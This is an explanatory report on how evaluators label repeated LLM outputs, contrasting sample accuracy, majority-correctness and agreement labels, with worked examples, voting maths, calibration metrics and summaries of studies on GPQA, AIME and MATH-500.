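# Majority-correctness and reference-answer labels for scoring sampled model outputs

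## Sampled answers, the answer key and the labels made from them

A large language model can answer the same question differently on each attempt, so evaluators often ask each question many times. They then label the outputs to measure how often the model is right and whether its most frequent answers are correct. An evaluator can compare every output with the answer the test's makers recorded as correct, or check only the most frequent answer. If the test has no recorded answer, the evaluator can still label each output by whether it agrees with the most frequent answer. These three procedures can give quite different figures for the same outputs.

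Voting over repeated answers dates back to Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), who proposed it in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* to raise accuracy. They prompted a model to write out its reasoning, sampled 40 outputs per question and kept the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% with a single answer to 74.4%. They also noticed that accuracy tended to be higher when more outputs agreed with the winning answer, and suggested that low agreement could indicate low confidence. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) points out that engineers now use agreement to decide which questions to pass to a more expensive model, how many samples to draw and when to withhold an answer, although voting was introduced to improve accuracy and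 not as a calibrated confidence score.

### Why one question gets several answers

A model works in tokens, word pieces that often run to three or four characters. At every step it computes a score z for each token that could come next, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T), with the sum running over all tokens j.

When the temperature T is above 0, the model draws the next token at random, weighted by probability, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes. Lowering T makes the more likely tokens even more likely. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at T = 1, they have probabilities of about 0.69 and 0.31 at T = 0.5, and about 0.98 and 0.02 at T = 0.1. At T = 0 the program takes the most likely token. One different token early on can change the whole chain of reasoning that follows, and sometimes the token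 that differs is the one that makes the answer right or wrong. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, give the example of a model that, under identical instructions, sometimes names the target of the cancer drug sotorasib as KRAS G12C (correct) and sometimes as KRAS G12D (incorrect).

Setting the temperature to zero does not quite remove the variation. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) attributes what remains to how providers batch requests and compress models, to other effects on their servers, and to graphics-card routines that do not return exactly the same result on every run. Many recent models also do not let users set the temperature. Of the 205 models catalogued in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), 33 lack this control, including OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5 family and Anthropic's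 releases from Opus 4.7 onward.

A service that accepts a temperature setting but ignores it is harder for an evaluator to notice than one that returns an error. According to *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a direct call to an OpenAI reasoning model with a temperature set returns an error, but the same call succeeds through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models. DeepSeek's documentation states that temperature has no effect on its reasoning model. The paper tested this by sending one prompt to DeepSeek's R1 twice with the temperature set to zero, and the amount of reasoning differed by roughly 13%. Two calls are weak evidence, since runs at a true zero can also differ, but the result is consistent with DeepSeek's statement.

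### From an output to a grade

An output may run to several paragraphs, but a vote needs short answers that can be counted, so a parser first extracts the answer from each output. Wang and colleagues prompted their models to finish with "The answer is" and, for arithmetic, took the first number after those words. Some outputs contain no answer that the parser can read, and studies treat these differently. Ding counts such an output as incorrect. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), a study of two small models on 198 graduate-level science questions, drops it before the vote. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Policy* for Inspect, its testing framework, scores a reply in the wrong format as incorrect and keeps it in the denominator.

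Dropping unreadable outputs instead of counting them as wrong can raise a model's measured accuracy a good deal. If four outputs in ten are unreadable and three of the other six are right, accuracy is 50% when the unreadable ones are dropped and 30% when they count as wrong. The choice makes little difference in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, because the parser read 99.5% of one model's outputs and 98.6% of the other's.

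The *answer key*, or reference answer, is the answer that the test's makers recorded as correct for a question. The *grader* is the rule or model that decides whether an output matches it. On multiple-choice questions, the grader only has to compare two letters. Free text is harder to grade, because a rule that compares strings will not match "1 October 1998" to a key of "1998". Many studies therefore use a second language model as the grader. Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues (2024) used Llama 3.1 in *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores*, and *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) used GPT-4o. The latter study compared GPT-4o with human annotators on 300 judgments and found a Cohen's κ of 0.92 (κ measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). Only 100 of those judgments were about correctness. The other 200 were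 about whether two answers were alike, which also has to be judged when voting over free text, because the answers must first be grouped by meaning.

### The labels

Let K be the number of outputs sampled for one question, a₁ to a_K the answers extracted from them, and g the key. Write 1[…] for a quantity that is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Then:

- The **key label** of output i is 1[aᵢ = g].
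- **Sample accuracy**, A, is the mean of the K key labels, in other words the share of outputs that match the key.
- The **majority answer**, m, is the most frequent answer among the K outputs, even if it has less than half of them.
- The **agreement label** of output i is 1[aᵢ = m].
- **Self-consistency**, C, is the mean of the K agreement labels, the share of outputs that give the majority answer.
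- **Majority-correctness**, M, is 1[m = g].

When sampled answers tie for most common, *When Self-Consistency Backfires* picks the one that comes first alphabetically, so that the answer key doesn't affect the choice.

The rest of this report relies on the distinction between quantities that need the answer key and those that don't. A and M both need it. A is the score of the average output, and M is the score of the voted answer. The agreement label and C don't use the key, so an evaluator can compute them even for a question that nobody has solved, but they also contain no information from outside the model about whether the answer is true.

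The gap between A and M remains as K grows. A settles at the probability that a single output is right, while M settles at 1 if the right answer is the model's most likely answer and at 0 if it isn't. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works this out for questions with two possible answers, where the right answer is the most likely one if its probability is above one half. Raising a model's accuracy on such a question from 49% to 51% moves A from about 0.49 to about 0.51, but moves M from 0 to 1.

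A common variant, the **low-temperature label**, grades a single answer sampled at low temperature instead of the vote or the average. It also needs the answer key. Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten outputs at temperature 1 to measure how much the answers varied, then drew one more at temperature 0.1 as an estimate of the model's best answer and scored accuracy on that one alone. *SENECA* (2026), a paper on estimating the spread of answers from few samples, follows the same practice. A model rates how well the answer matches the key from 0 to 100, and anything above 70 passes. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* grades one answer at temperature 0 and measures agreement over 20 samples at temperature 1.

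The low-temperature answer will often be the majority answer, but it need not be, because a vote can combine several lines of reasoning that reach the same answer, while the low-temperature answer comes from only one. Wang and colleagues give an example in which PaLM-540B had to find the distance between two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. When the model took the most likely token at each step, it answered 40 miles. The sampled solutions that they print use different reasoning to reach the correct answer, 25 miles.

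### Ten votes on one question

The example question has four options, W, X, Y and Z. Of the K = 10 outputs, six answer W, three answer X, one answers Y and none answer Z. The extra low-temperature answer is W. The table gives every label twice, once with W as the key and once with X.

| Quantity | Needs the key? | Key is W | Key is X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answer | No | W | W |
| Self-consistency C | No | 0.6 | 0.6 |
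| Agreement labels | No | 1 for the six W outputs, 0 for the other four | The same |
| Key labels | Yes | 1 for the six W outputs, 0 for the other four | 1 for the three X outputs, 0 for the other seven |
| Sample accuracy A | Yes | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Majority-correctness M | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| Low-temperature label | Yes | 1 | 0 |

When W is the key, the agreement labels and the key labels match on all ten outputs, and A equals C. The same is true of any question with M = 1. When X is the key, the question has a *wrong majority*, meaning the majority answer is incorrect. The two sets of labels then match only on the Y output, which gets 0 from both. The six incorrect W outputs get an agreement label of 1, and the three correct X outputs get 0. Whenever the majority is wrong, A is at most 1 − C.

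### What "majority label" can mean

Papers use "majority label" and similar terms for both M and the agreement label. *TTVS* (2026), a method for training a model on questions without an answer key, uses the majority answer itself as the "pseudo-label" and gives an output a reward of 1 for matching it. That reward is the agreement label. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* also uses "pseudo-label" for a label made without a key, and distinguishes it from the probability that an output is correct. Ding's "majority-correct indicator", which he also calls the "deployment label", is M. M is also the target in *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), where a small statistical model predicts whether the answer that wins a vote among four outputs is correct. Only M requires an answer key, so the quickest way to tell which label a paper means is to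 check whether computing it required one.

The same problem arises in testing software. By default, Inspect averages the grades of repeated runs, which gives A. According to UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics*, it also offers a "mode" option, which returns the most common *grade*, not the grade of the most common *answer*, so a user could easily mistake it for a majority vote. The two agree in the ten-vote example, but they differ if the votes are 4, 3, 3 and 0 and the key matches the answer with 4 votes. The majority answer is then right, so M = 1, but "mode" returns "incorrect" because six of the ten grades are "incorrect". The other widely used program, lm-evaluation-harness, grades only the first output unless the user asks for the mean, and a true majority vote requires a separate filter before grading, according to its *Scoring & Metrics*.

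### Measuring whether confidence tracks correctness

A *confidence signal* is any number meant to rank answers by how likely they are to be right. Examples include a percentage that the model states, the probability of a token, and C. Tests of such signals often use three statistics, and four invented questions can illustrate the first two. The questions have C values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and A values of 0.9, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, so the majority answer is right only on the first and third.

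**Spearman correlation** (ρ) measures how closely two rankings agree, from −1 for exactly opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. C and A rank the four questions in the same order except that the second and third are swapped, so ρ is 0.8.

**AUROC** is the probability that a randomly chosen correct case has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With M as the label, there are four pairs of one right and one wrong majority. C is higher for the right majority in three of them, and in the fourth it is 0.6 for the right majority and 0.8 for the wrong one, so the AUROC is 0.75. The predictor in *From BERT to Frontier Agents*, which combines seven signals including the winner's share of the vote, reached an AUROC of 0.833 on 100 questions.

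**Expected calibration error** (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence. If ten answers have a confidence of 0.8 and five are right, the gap is 0.3. If ten more have a confidence of 0.6 and six are right, their gap is zero, and the ECE over all twenty is 0.15. Overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out among answers with the same confidence. Manggala and colleagues construct four answers with a confidence of 0.8 whose true chances of being right are 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0. These chances average 0.8, so the calibration error is zero, even though none of the four answers has a 0.8 chance of being right.

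ECE also treats the signal as a probability, although C is not really one. With ten outputs and four options, some answer must get at least three votes, so C cannot fall below 0.3, even for a model that guesses and is right a quarter of the time. On AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, the ten outputs could all differ and C could drop to 0.1. Ding still reports ECE for C, to check what happens when a system uses agreement as if it were a probability. Spearman correlation and AUROC depend only on the order of the values, so the minimum value of C does not by itself lower its score on those metrics.

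## How a majority vote changes a model's score

A model's score on a test is an average over the questions, of A for single outputs or of M for the vote. The simplest case is a question with two possible answers. If each output is right with probability p and K is odd, the majority answer is right whenever more than half of the outputs are, and the binomial formula gives the probability:

P(M = 1) = Σ (K choose j) pʲ (1 − p)ᴷ⁻ʲ, with the sum running over j from (K + 1)/2 to K.

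With K = 5 and p = 0.6, the probability of exactly three right outputs is 0.346, of exactly four 0.259 and of five 0.078. The majority is therefore right 68.3% of the time, compared with 60% for a single output. At p = 0.4, the majority is right 31.7% of the time. Voting raises the score by 8.3 percentage points on the first kind of question and lowers it by the same amount on the second, so on a test with equal numbers of each, average A and average M are both 0.5. If 70% of the questions have p = 0.6 and the rest have p = 0.4, voting raises the average from 0.54 to 0.57. If the proportions are reversed, it lowers the average from 0.46 to 0.43.

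*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) measured both effects on yes-or-no decisions, in which a model judged whether a piece of work met each item on a marking list. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was right more than half of the time on 80.2% of the items for coding tasks, and on those items a vote of seven was right 99.6% of the time. On the other 19.8%, a single call was right 10.5% of the time, a vote of three 6.5%, a vote of seven 2.4% and a vote of nine never. The formula predicts the steady fall from one call to seven, but the result for nine had to be zero because the paper sorted the items by the same nine runs that then voted.

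Average M can rise and then fall as K grows, because M changes at different speeds on the two kinds of question. Suppose that half of a test's questions have p = 0.8 and half have p = 0.45. Average A is 0.625. Five votes raise the average to 0.67, because accuracy rises 14 points on the first half and falls only four on the second. With 101 votes, the majority is right on nearly all of the first half but only 16% of the second, so the average is down to 0.58, and it approaches 0.50 as more votes are added. According to *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Chen and colleagues reported such a curve in 2024 and explained it by a mixture of easy and hard questions. A mixture doesn't guarantee a visible fall, though. The 7-billion-parameter model in *When Self-Consistency Backfires* was also tested on questions of very mixed difficulty, but its average on 151 of them moved by only half a point between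 one vote and 64.

### How the wrong answers are spread

With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half of the votes. Suppose that an output is right with probability 0.40 and that three wrong answers have a probability of 0.20 each. As K grows, A tends to 0.40 and M tends to 1, because the right answer is the most likely one. If a single wrong answer has the whole 0.60 instead, A still tends to 0.40, but M tends to 0.

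*Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves these limits from the law of large numbers, and shows that the right answer's chance of beating an equally likely wrong one tends to ½. The same contrast is weaker with only five votes, where M averages 0.51 when the wrong answers are spread evenly (breaking ties at random) and 0.32 when they coincide. Since the limit depends only on the model's distribution of answers, *Best-of-∞* (2025) sets out to estimate it, and varies the number of samples according to how clear the winner already is.

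A and M can therefore rank two models differently. Suppose one model is right with probability 0.6 on every question of a two-answer test, and another is always right on 70% of the questions and always wrong on the rest. The second model has the higher A, 0.70 against 0.60, but voting can't change its score because its outputs never differ. The first model reaches 0.68 with five votes and 0.71 with seven, and approaches 1 as the number of votes grows. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) observed a reversal of this kind between real models. It also shows that the mean of p over the questions and the mean of p² are enough to put upper and lower bounds on average M for any K. Two calls per question are enough to estimate both means, because the mean of p² is the chance that two calls on the same question are both right. In the example, the mean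 of p² is 0.36 for the first model and 0.70 for the second.

### Questions that lose from voting

As K grows, voting raises a question's score by 1 − p if the right answer wins and lowers it by p if the right answer loses. A losing answer can have at most half of the outputs, so no question can lose more than 50 points. With four options, a right answer can win with little more than a quarter of the outputs, so the gain can approach 75 points. Voting can therefore lower the score on most questions and still raise the average. If six questions in ten have p = 0.1 and four have p = 0.6, with all wrong outputs on one answer, a large vote lowers the score by 10 points on each of the six and raises it by 40 on each of the four, so the average rises from 0.30 to 0.40.

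*When Self-Consistency Backfires*, a preprint first posted in August 2026, measured how common such losses are. Its 198 science questions make up GPQA Diamond, a test with four options per question, and its two models were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, neither of them trained for long reasoning. The author drew 64 outputs per question, formed hypotheses on 47 questions, and fixed the predictions publicly before analysing the other 151. One prediction was that voting over 64 outputs would lower accuracy on at least a third of the questions. On the held-out questions it did so on 60.3% for Qwen and 65.6% for Llama. (Three questions that the author had already explored were among the 151 by mistake, too few to affect the result.)

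| All 198 questions | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, one output | 0.342 | 0.273 |
| Average accuracy, vote of 64 | 0.369 | 0.313 |
| Share of questions on which voting lowered accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Largest loss on one question | 47 points | 46 points |
| Largest gain on one question | 66 points | 70 points |

The largest losses are just under the limit of 50 points, and the largest gains are just under the limit of 75. The rise in Qwen's average is less reliable than it looks in the table, because it comes entirely from the 47 exploratory questions, which were easier. On the other 151 questions, the average was 0.318 both before and after voting. Llama is also a weak case, since guessing alone would give it a score of 0.25.

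The 56.6% share of harmed questions mostly reflects how hard the test was for Qwen. The paper counts a question as harmed if the vote is less accurate than a single output by any amount, which in practice means that the majority is wrong and at least one output is right. A question with one right output in 64 counts as much as a question that loses 47 points. Qwen's average M was 0.369, so the majority was wrong on about 63% of the questions, and the share of harmed questions could only have been low if all 64 outputs had been wrong on many of those.

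The share of cases with a wrong majority and at least one right output is far lower on questions that suit the models better. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) sampled 16 outputs from each of three models on each of 150 questions. The majority was right in 78.4% of cases and at least one output was right in 87.7%, so the share was about 9%. In more than half of the cases with a wrong majority, none of the 16 outputs was right, so there was no right output for the vote to discard.

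Voting usually raises a model's average score over a whole test. In *SafeLawBench* (2025), a safety benchmark, it raised the average scores of 18 out of 20 models, and the only one to fall, Vicuna-13B, lost 0.6%. All 18 had average accuracies above 49%. Stronger models should be expected to gain, since their most likely answer is more often right, but the other two models are too few to show what happens below that level.

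If a system knew on which questions voting lowers accuracy, it could give a single output on those and vote on the rest. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* used the answer key to choose the best number of votes for each question, and average accuracy rose to 0.486 for Qwen and 0.440 for Llama. Those figures are somewhat too high because the paper used the same outputs to choose the number of votes and to compute the score. Its corrected estimate is a gain over a single output of 10 to 12 points for Qwen and 11 to 14 for Llama. The paper found no way to achieve this gain without the answer key. It tested a rule of drawing eight outputs, stopping if at least three quarters of them agreed, and otherwise voting over 64. This scored 0.368 on Qwen, compared with 0.369 for always voting over 64. The probability of the answer letter was no better at picking the right output within a question.

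### Reasoning and repeated wrong answers

A wrong majority forms more easily when wrong outputs repeat the same answer. Althoubi's September 2026 preprint, *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested whether written-out reasoning causes this repetition. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two usually also differ in training and size. Qwen3 avoids this problem because its reasoning can be switched on or off without changing its weights. Althoubi tested the 8-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions in both modes, along with four other models. Each setup produced eight outputs for each of 1,171 questions from five tests, for a total of 74,944 outputs, half of them from Qwen3.

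Let n be the number of wrong outputs on a question, and n(a) the number of those that give the wrong answer a. The probability that two different wrong outputs, picked at random, give the same answer is

collision = Σ n(a)(n(a) − 1) / (n(n − 1)), with the sum running over the wrong answers.

Suppose that three of eight outputs are right. If the five wrong outputs split 2, 2 and 1 among three answers, the collision is (2 + 2 + 0)/20 = 0.2, and the right answer wins with three votes. If all five wrong outputs agree, the collision is 1 and the right answer loses five to three. A is 0.375 in both cases.

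Turning reasoning on raised the average collision in all ten comparisons (five tests at two model sizes), by a median of 0.133. On GPQA Diamond, it rose from 0.609 to 0.744 for the larger model. Reasoning also makes the model right more often, so the questions with at least two wrong outputs differ between the two modes, and those that remain with reasoning on could be harder. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on questions where both modes produced at least two errors. The collision rose in all nine comparisons that had enough such questions, by a median of 0.124. Several of the differences are within sampling error, and the ten comparisons involve only two sets of weights, so the main evidence is that the collision rose in every comparison.

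Reasoning also leaves fewer questions on which a wrong majority can form, so voting does not necessarily help reasoning models less. The share of questions with fewer than half of the outputs right fell in all ten comparisons, from an average of 36.9% to 13.6%. The smallest reduction was on GPQA Diamond, from 47.0% to 33.9% for the 8-billion-parameter model. Some of these questions had no right output, so voting could not have changed their score. On questions where most outputs were right, voting almost never produced a wrong answer.

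There is weaker evidence that the repeated errors make the vote itself worse. On questions where at least one output but fewer than half were right, the 8-billion-parameter model's vote was right 6.7% of the time with reasoning and 13.0% without. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the figures were 14.9% and 20.1%. Both differences are in the expected direction, but there are few such questions when the models use reasoning, and the difference across all eight model configurations could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

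The gain in the total score is also hard to interpret. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, eight votes added 1.1 points for the four reasoning configurations and 3.5 points for the four others. Althoubi warns against reading this as a penalty for reasoning, because the reasoning models had less room to improve, and both groups gained about a quarter of the points they had left to gain. On GPQA Diamond, the reasoning configurations gained more than the others, 5.3 points compared with 3.5.

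These gains are measured from the accuracy of one output per question, which is a noisier baseline than A. Qwen3-8B with reasoning scored 94.8% on one output, 95.7% averaged over all eight (A) and 96.4% after the vote, so it gained 1.6 points from the first baseline and 0.7 from the second. Voting closed about 16% of this model's gap between A and 100% with reasoning on, and 32% with reasoning off. For Qwen3-32B, the figures are 26% and 27%. The gains with reasoning on and off are therefore still about equal for the larger model when measured from A, but for the smaller model the equal gains depend on which outputs came first.

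### The number of votes, ties and unreadable outputs

M changes systematically with the number of outputs, K, but A doesn't. Qwen2.5-7B's average M on GPQA Diamond was 0.342 at K = 1, 0.362 at K = 32 and 0.369 at K = 64, so a value of M is hard to interpret without knowing K.

An even K also allows ties on two-answer questions. With four votes and p = 0.6, at least three outputs are right 47.5% of the time, and the vote is tied 34.6% of the time. Breaking ties at random raises M to 64.8% on average, the same as with three votes. Counting ties as incorrect leaves M at 47.5%, below the 60% of a single output. With more than two options, an odd K can also produce ties. In the earlier example of five votes, where the right answer has a probability of 0.40 and three wrong ones have 0.20 each, M averages 0.51 with random tie-breaking and 0.39 if ties count as incorrect, compared with 0.40 for a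 single output.

Large votes produce fewer ties, but even a few can matter when the gain from voting is small. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, only five of Qwen's 198 questions ended in a tie when all their outputs were counted. Across 5,000 rounds of random tie-breaking, the average M ranged from 0.362 to 0.383, a spread of about two points, while the gain from voting was 2.7 points. The paper's rule of breaking ties alphabetically did not bias M much, because the right answers were spread almost evenly over A to D. It would inflate M on a test whose right answers were mostly A.

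Outputs with no readable answer can be dropped or counted as votes for "no answer". On one GPQA question, 33 of Qwen's 65 outputs had no readable answer. The paper normally drops such outputs, and voting then did no harm on that question. An earlier script counted them as votes, which gave "no answer" the majority and made the number of questions harmed by voting 113 instead of 112.

Other studies combine these rules differently. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) takes 16 votes per question on MMLU-Pro, a ten-option test. It drops unreadable outputs and counts ties as incorrect. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), Wind, Nguyen and colleagues count unreadable outputs as votes for "no answer" and mark the question incorrect if "no answer" wins or ties for first place. They settle other ties alphabetically. The table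 applies each set of rules to two invented questions, each with ten outputs and A as the right answer.

| Rules | Five outputs give A, five give B | Four give A, one gives B, five are unreadable |
|---|---|---|
| *When Self-Consistency Backfires* | M = 1 | M = 1 |
| *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* | M = 0 | M = 1 |
| Wind and colleagues | M = 1 | M = 0 |

Ties don't affect sample accuracy, which is 0.5 on the first question under any of these rules.

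### Choosing the score that fits the use

The clinical study by Wind and colleagues, from May 2026, is a useful example of reporting because it gives the scores side by side. Eight models answered 200 multiple-choice questions in radiology, once with the most likely token at each step and 20 times at temperature 0.7 (five and three times for two DeepSeek models, to save computation). Without background text, the single answers were right 79.3% of the time, the sampled outputs 79.8% and the votes 80.0%. With text retrieved from a radiology reference site, the figures were 80.8%, 80.4% and 81.2%. These differences are well within the uncertainty of a 200-question test, where the 95% interval for the vote without background text runs from 74.6% to 85.0%.

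The scores are close because the models rarely changed their answers. The study's measure of stability, which is 100% when all outputs for a question agree, averaged 96.7% without background text. When all outputs agree, A and M are equal, whether the answer is right or wrong. From the vote's 80.0% alone, a reader couldn't tell whether voting had improved a less accurate model or changed almost nothing.

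If a hospital sent each question to the model once at temperature 0.7, its doctors would get right answers at a rate of about A. If the system always took the most likely token, the score of that single answer would apply instead. M applies only if the system votes with the same K and the same rules for ties and unreadable outputs.

For users who can check answers themselves, for instance by running a program against its tests, the most relevant figure is how often at least one output is right, which neither score measures. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, at least one output was right in 87.7% of cases, while the majority vote was right in 78.4%.

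Developers may also have to compare a single output from one system with a vote from another. According to Althoubi's figures for MATH-500, one output from Qwen3-8B with reasoning took about 5,250 tokens on average and was right 95.7% of the time. Eight outputs without reasoning took about 9,600 tokens, and their vote was right 89.4% of the time. This comparison uses A for the single output and M for the vote.

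## How the label changes the correlation between agreement and correctness

Systems that choose answers by majority vote often use the size of the majority to decide how much to trust the answer. To test this, an evaluator correlates self-consistency C with correctness over many questions, and has to choose a label for correctness. Sample accuracy A and majority-correctness M can give quite different correlations for the same outputs, because A depends partly on C.

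### How C limits A

As the ten-vote example showed, A equals C if the majority answer is right and is at most 1 − C if it is wrong. When the majority answer is wrong, A also cannot exceed C, because the right answer cannot have more votes than the majority answer. In that case, A is exactly 1 − C if there are only two possible answers and every output is readable.

When the majority is right, A equals C, so it rises from 0.6 to 0.9 as C does. When the majority is wrong, A is at most 1 − C, so its upper limit falls from 0.4 to 0.1. M is 1 for a right majority and 0 for a wrong one at either level of agreement. Scoring C against A therefore rewards high agreement more when the majority is right, and penalizes it more when the majority is wrong, than scoring C against M does.

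The covariances show when each effect wins. Let π be the share of questions with a right majority, c₁ the average C on those questions, and c₀ and a₀ the averages of C and A on the questions with a wrong majority. Then:

cov(C, M) = π(1 − π)(c₁ − c₀)

cov(C, A) = π(1 − π)(c₁ − c₀)(c₁ − a₀) + π · var₁(C) + (1 − π) · cov₀(C, A)

Here var₁ is the variance over right majorities and cov₀ the covariance over wrong ones. The variance can't be negative, so the second term raises the correlation with A. The third term usually lowers it when wrong majorities are large, because the limit of 1 − C falls as C rises. When C is below one half, this limit has little effect, and the third term can even be positive. A higher π gives the second term more weight and the third term less, so A should tend to give the higher correlation for models with high majority accuracy. Spearman correlation uses ranks, so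 the formula is only a guide to it.

Because A is never larger than C, C can't be underconfident on any question when it is compared with the key labels. The calibration error against those labels is therefore average C minus average A, however the evaluator groups the questions. C can be underconfident against M, for example when six outputs in ten agree on the right answer.

### Six questions and two answer keys

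The table gives six invented questions with ten outputs each. The two answer keys differ only on question 5, where the outputs split 6, 3 and 1 among three answers. The first key marks the answer given by three outputs as correct, and the second marks the answer given by six.

| Question | C | A, first key | M, first key | A, second key | M, second key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 |
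| 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| **ρ with C** | | **0.37** | **0.49** | **0.43** | **0.21** |

M gives the higher correlation with the first key, but with the second key A's correlation is twice as high as M's. Changing the key on question 5 lowered M's correlation and raised A's, although every value of C stayed the same. Agreement on question 5 is low. Its majority answer was wrong under the first key, which supports the use of C, and right under the second, which is evidence against it. The change also made A equal to C on that question.

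Question 2, where a large majority is wrong, lowers the correlation with A more than the correlation with M. Without this question, the first key gives correlations of 0.90 with A and 0.87 with M. Including it lowers them by 0.53 and 0.38, respectively.

### Why the agreement label cannot test agreement

If an evaluator without an answer key correlates C with the agreement labels instead, the correlation across questions is exactly 1 for any model whose C varies, because the mean of a question's agreement labels is C. For the same reason, the calibration error is exactly 0. Both results hold even for a model that gets every question wrong.

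The circularity is harder to notice when the evaluator works with single outputs. The six questions have 60 outputs, of which 45 give the majority answer. If every output takes its question's C as its confidence, the AUROC against the agreement labels is 0.76. This respectable-looking result arises only because questions with high C have more outputs in the majority, and nobody has checked whether any answer is correct.

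The opposite mistake is to use the answer key to compute the confidence score. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), a study of Google's Gemma 3 4B model, reports an AUROC of 0.999 for "self-consistency" over ten samples. The paper describes the distribution of this score by the number of *correct* samples. On 2,000 questions, all ten were correct for 48.2% and none for 36.5%. If the score was this count, it was A and not C, and a high AUROC is expected because the share of correct outputs is itself a measure of correctness. A system could not compute such a score for a new question without the answer key.

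However, agreement can validly predict further agreement. Ding simulated a rule that stops sampling once the outputs reach a consensus. It used an average of 19.8 outputs per question instead of 50, and its majority answers had the same 60.3% error rate. The rule only has to predict which answer would win a larger vote, so it can save money even if that answer is often wrong.

### An audit with 265,000 outputs

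The most detailed evidence on A and M as labels comes from Ding's July 2026 preprint. The outputs came from 53 participants ("runners") in a graduate course. Each runner received one of three comparisons within OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family: nano, the smallest model, against mini, the middle one; mini answering directly against mini prompted to write out its reasoning (chain-of-thought); or mini against the full GPT-4.1. The questions came from GPQA Diamond and AIME.

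All runners sampled K = 50 outputs per question from each model at a temperature of 1. In each test, a runner used the same 25 questions for both sides of the comparison. This gives 5,300 combinations of runner, model and question, and 265,000 outputs. Runners often had questions in common, so the 5,300 combinations cover only 394 different questions.

These entries are not independent, because results from the same runner share a prompt and results from different runners share questions. To account for the shared prompts, Ding drew 53 runners at random with replacement, drew questions with replacement within each runner, recomputed the correlation, and repeated this 2,000 times. The interval covers the middle 95% of the recomputed correlations. A second version resampled questions instead of runners.

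The table orders the results by majority accuracy within each test.

| Model (compared with) | Average C | Average M | ρ(C, A) | ρ(C, M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPQA Diamond** | | | | |
| nano (mini) | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4.1 (mini) | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| mini (nano) | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| mini (chain of thought) | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| mini (GPT-4.1) | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
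| mini, chain of thought (mini) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| **AIME** | | | | |
| GPT-4.1 (mini) | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| nano (mini) | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| mini (GPT-4.1) | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| mini (nano) | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| mini (chain of thought) | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| mini, chain of thought (mini) | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

All twelve correlations with M are positive, and they remain so under both kinds of resampling and after correcting for twelve tests. Only one correlation with A, nano's on GPQA, has an interval that includes zero (−0.04 to 0.29).

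Within each test, A gives the lower correlation for the entries with the lowest majority accuracy and the higher correlation for the rest. The switch occurs at a majority accuracy between 0.48 and 0.51 on GPQA and between 0.32 and 0.36 on AIME. The covariance formula predicts this pattern. The lower crossing point on AIME makes sense because wrong answers there can scatter over many integers, and when they do, C is often too low for the limit of 1 − C to matter.

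This pattern comes from reading the table, and Ding did not test it. Several of the gaps are only 0.01, the intervals are wide, and three of the six entries for each test come from the same model with the same kind of prompt. Nano's GPQA interval for the correlation with M runs from 0.07 to 0.34 and overlaps most of the interval for the correlation with A.

### What chain of thought changed

The choice of label affects the conclusion about chain-of-thought prompting on GPQA. The prompt raised mini's correlation by 0.199 with A (interval 0.049 to 0.367) and by 0.123 with M (interval −0.030 to 0.265). Resampling questions instead of runners moved the lower end of the M interval to 0.016. On AIME, the increase with M was 0.031, and its interval included zero.

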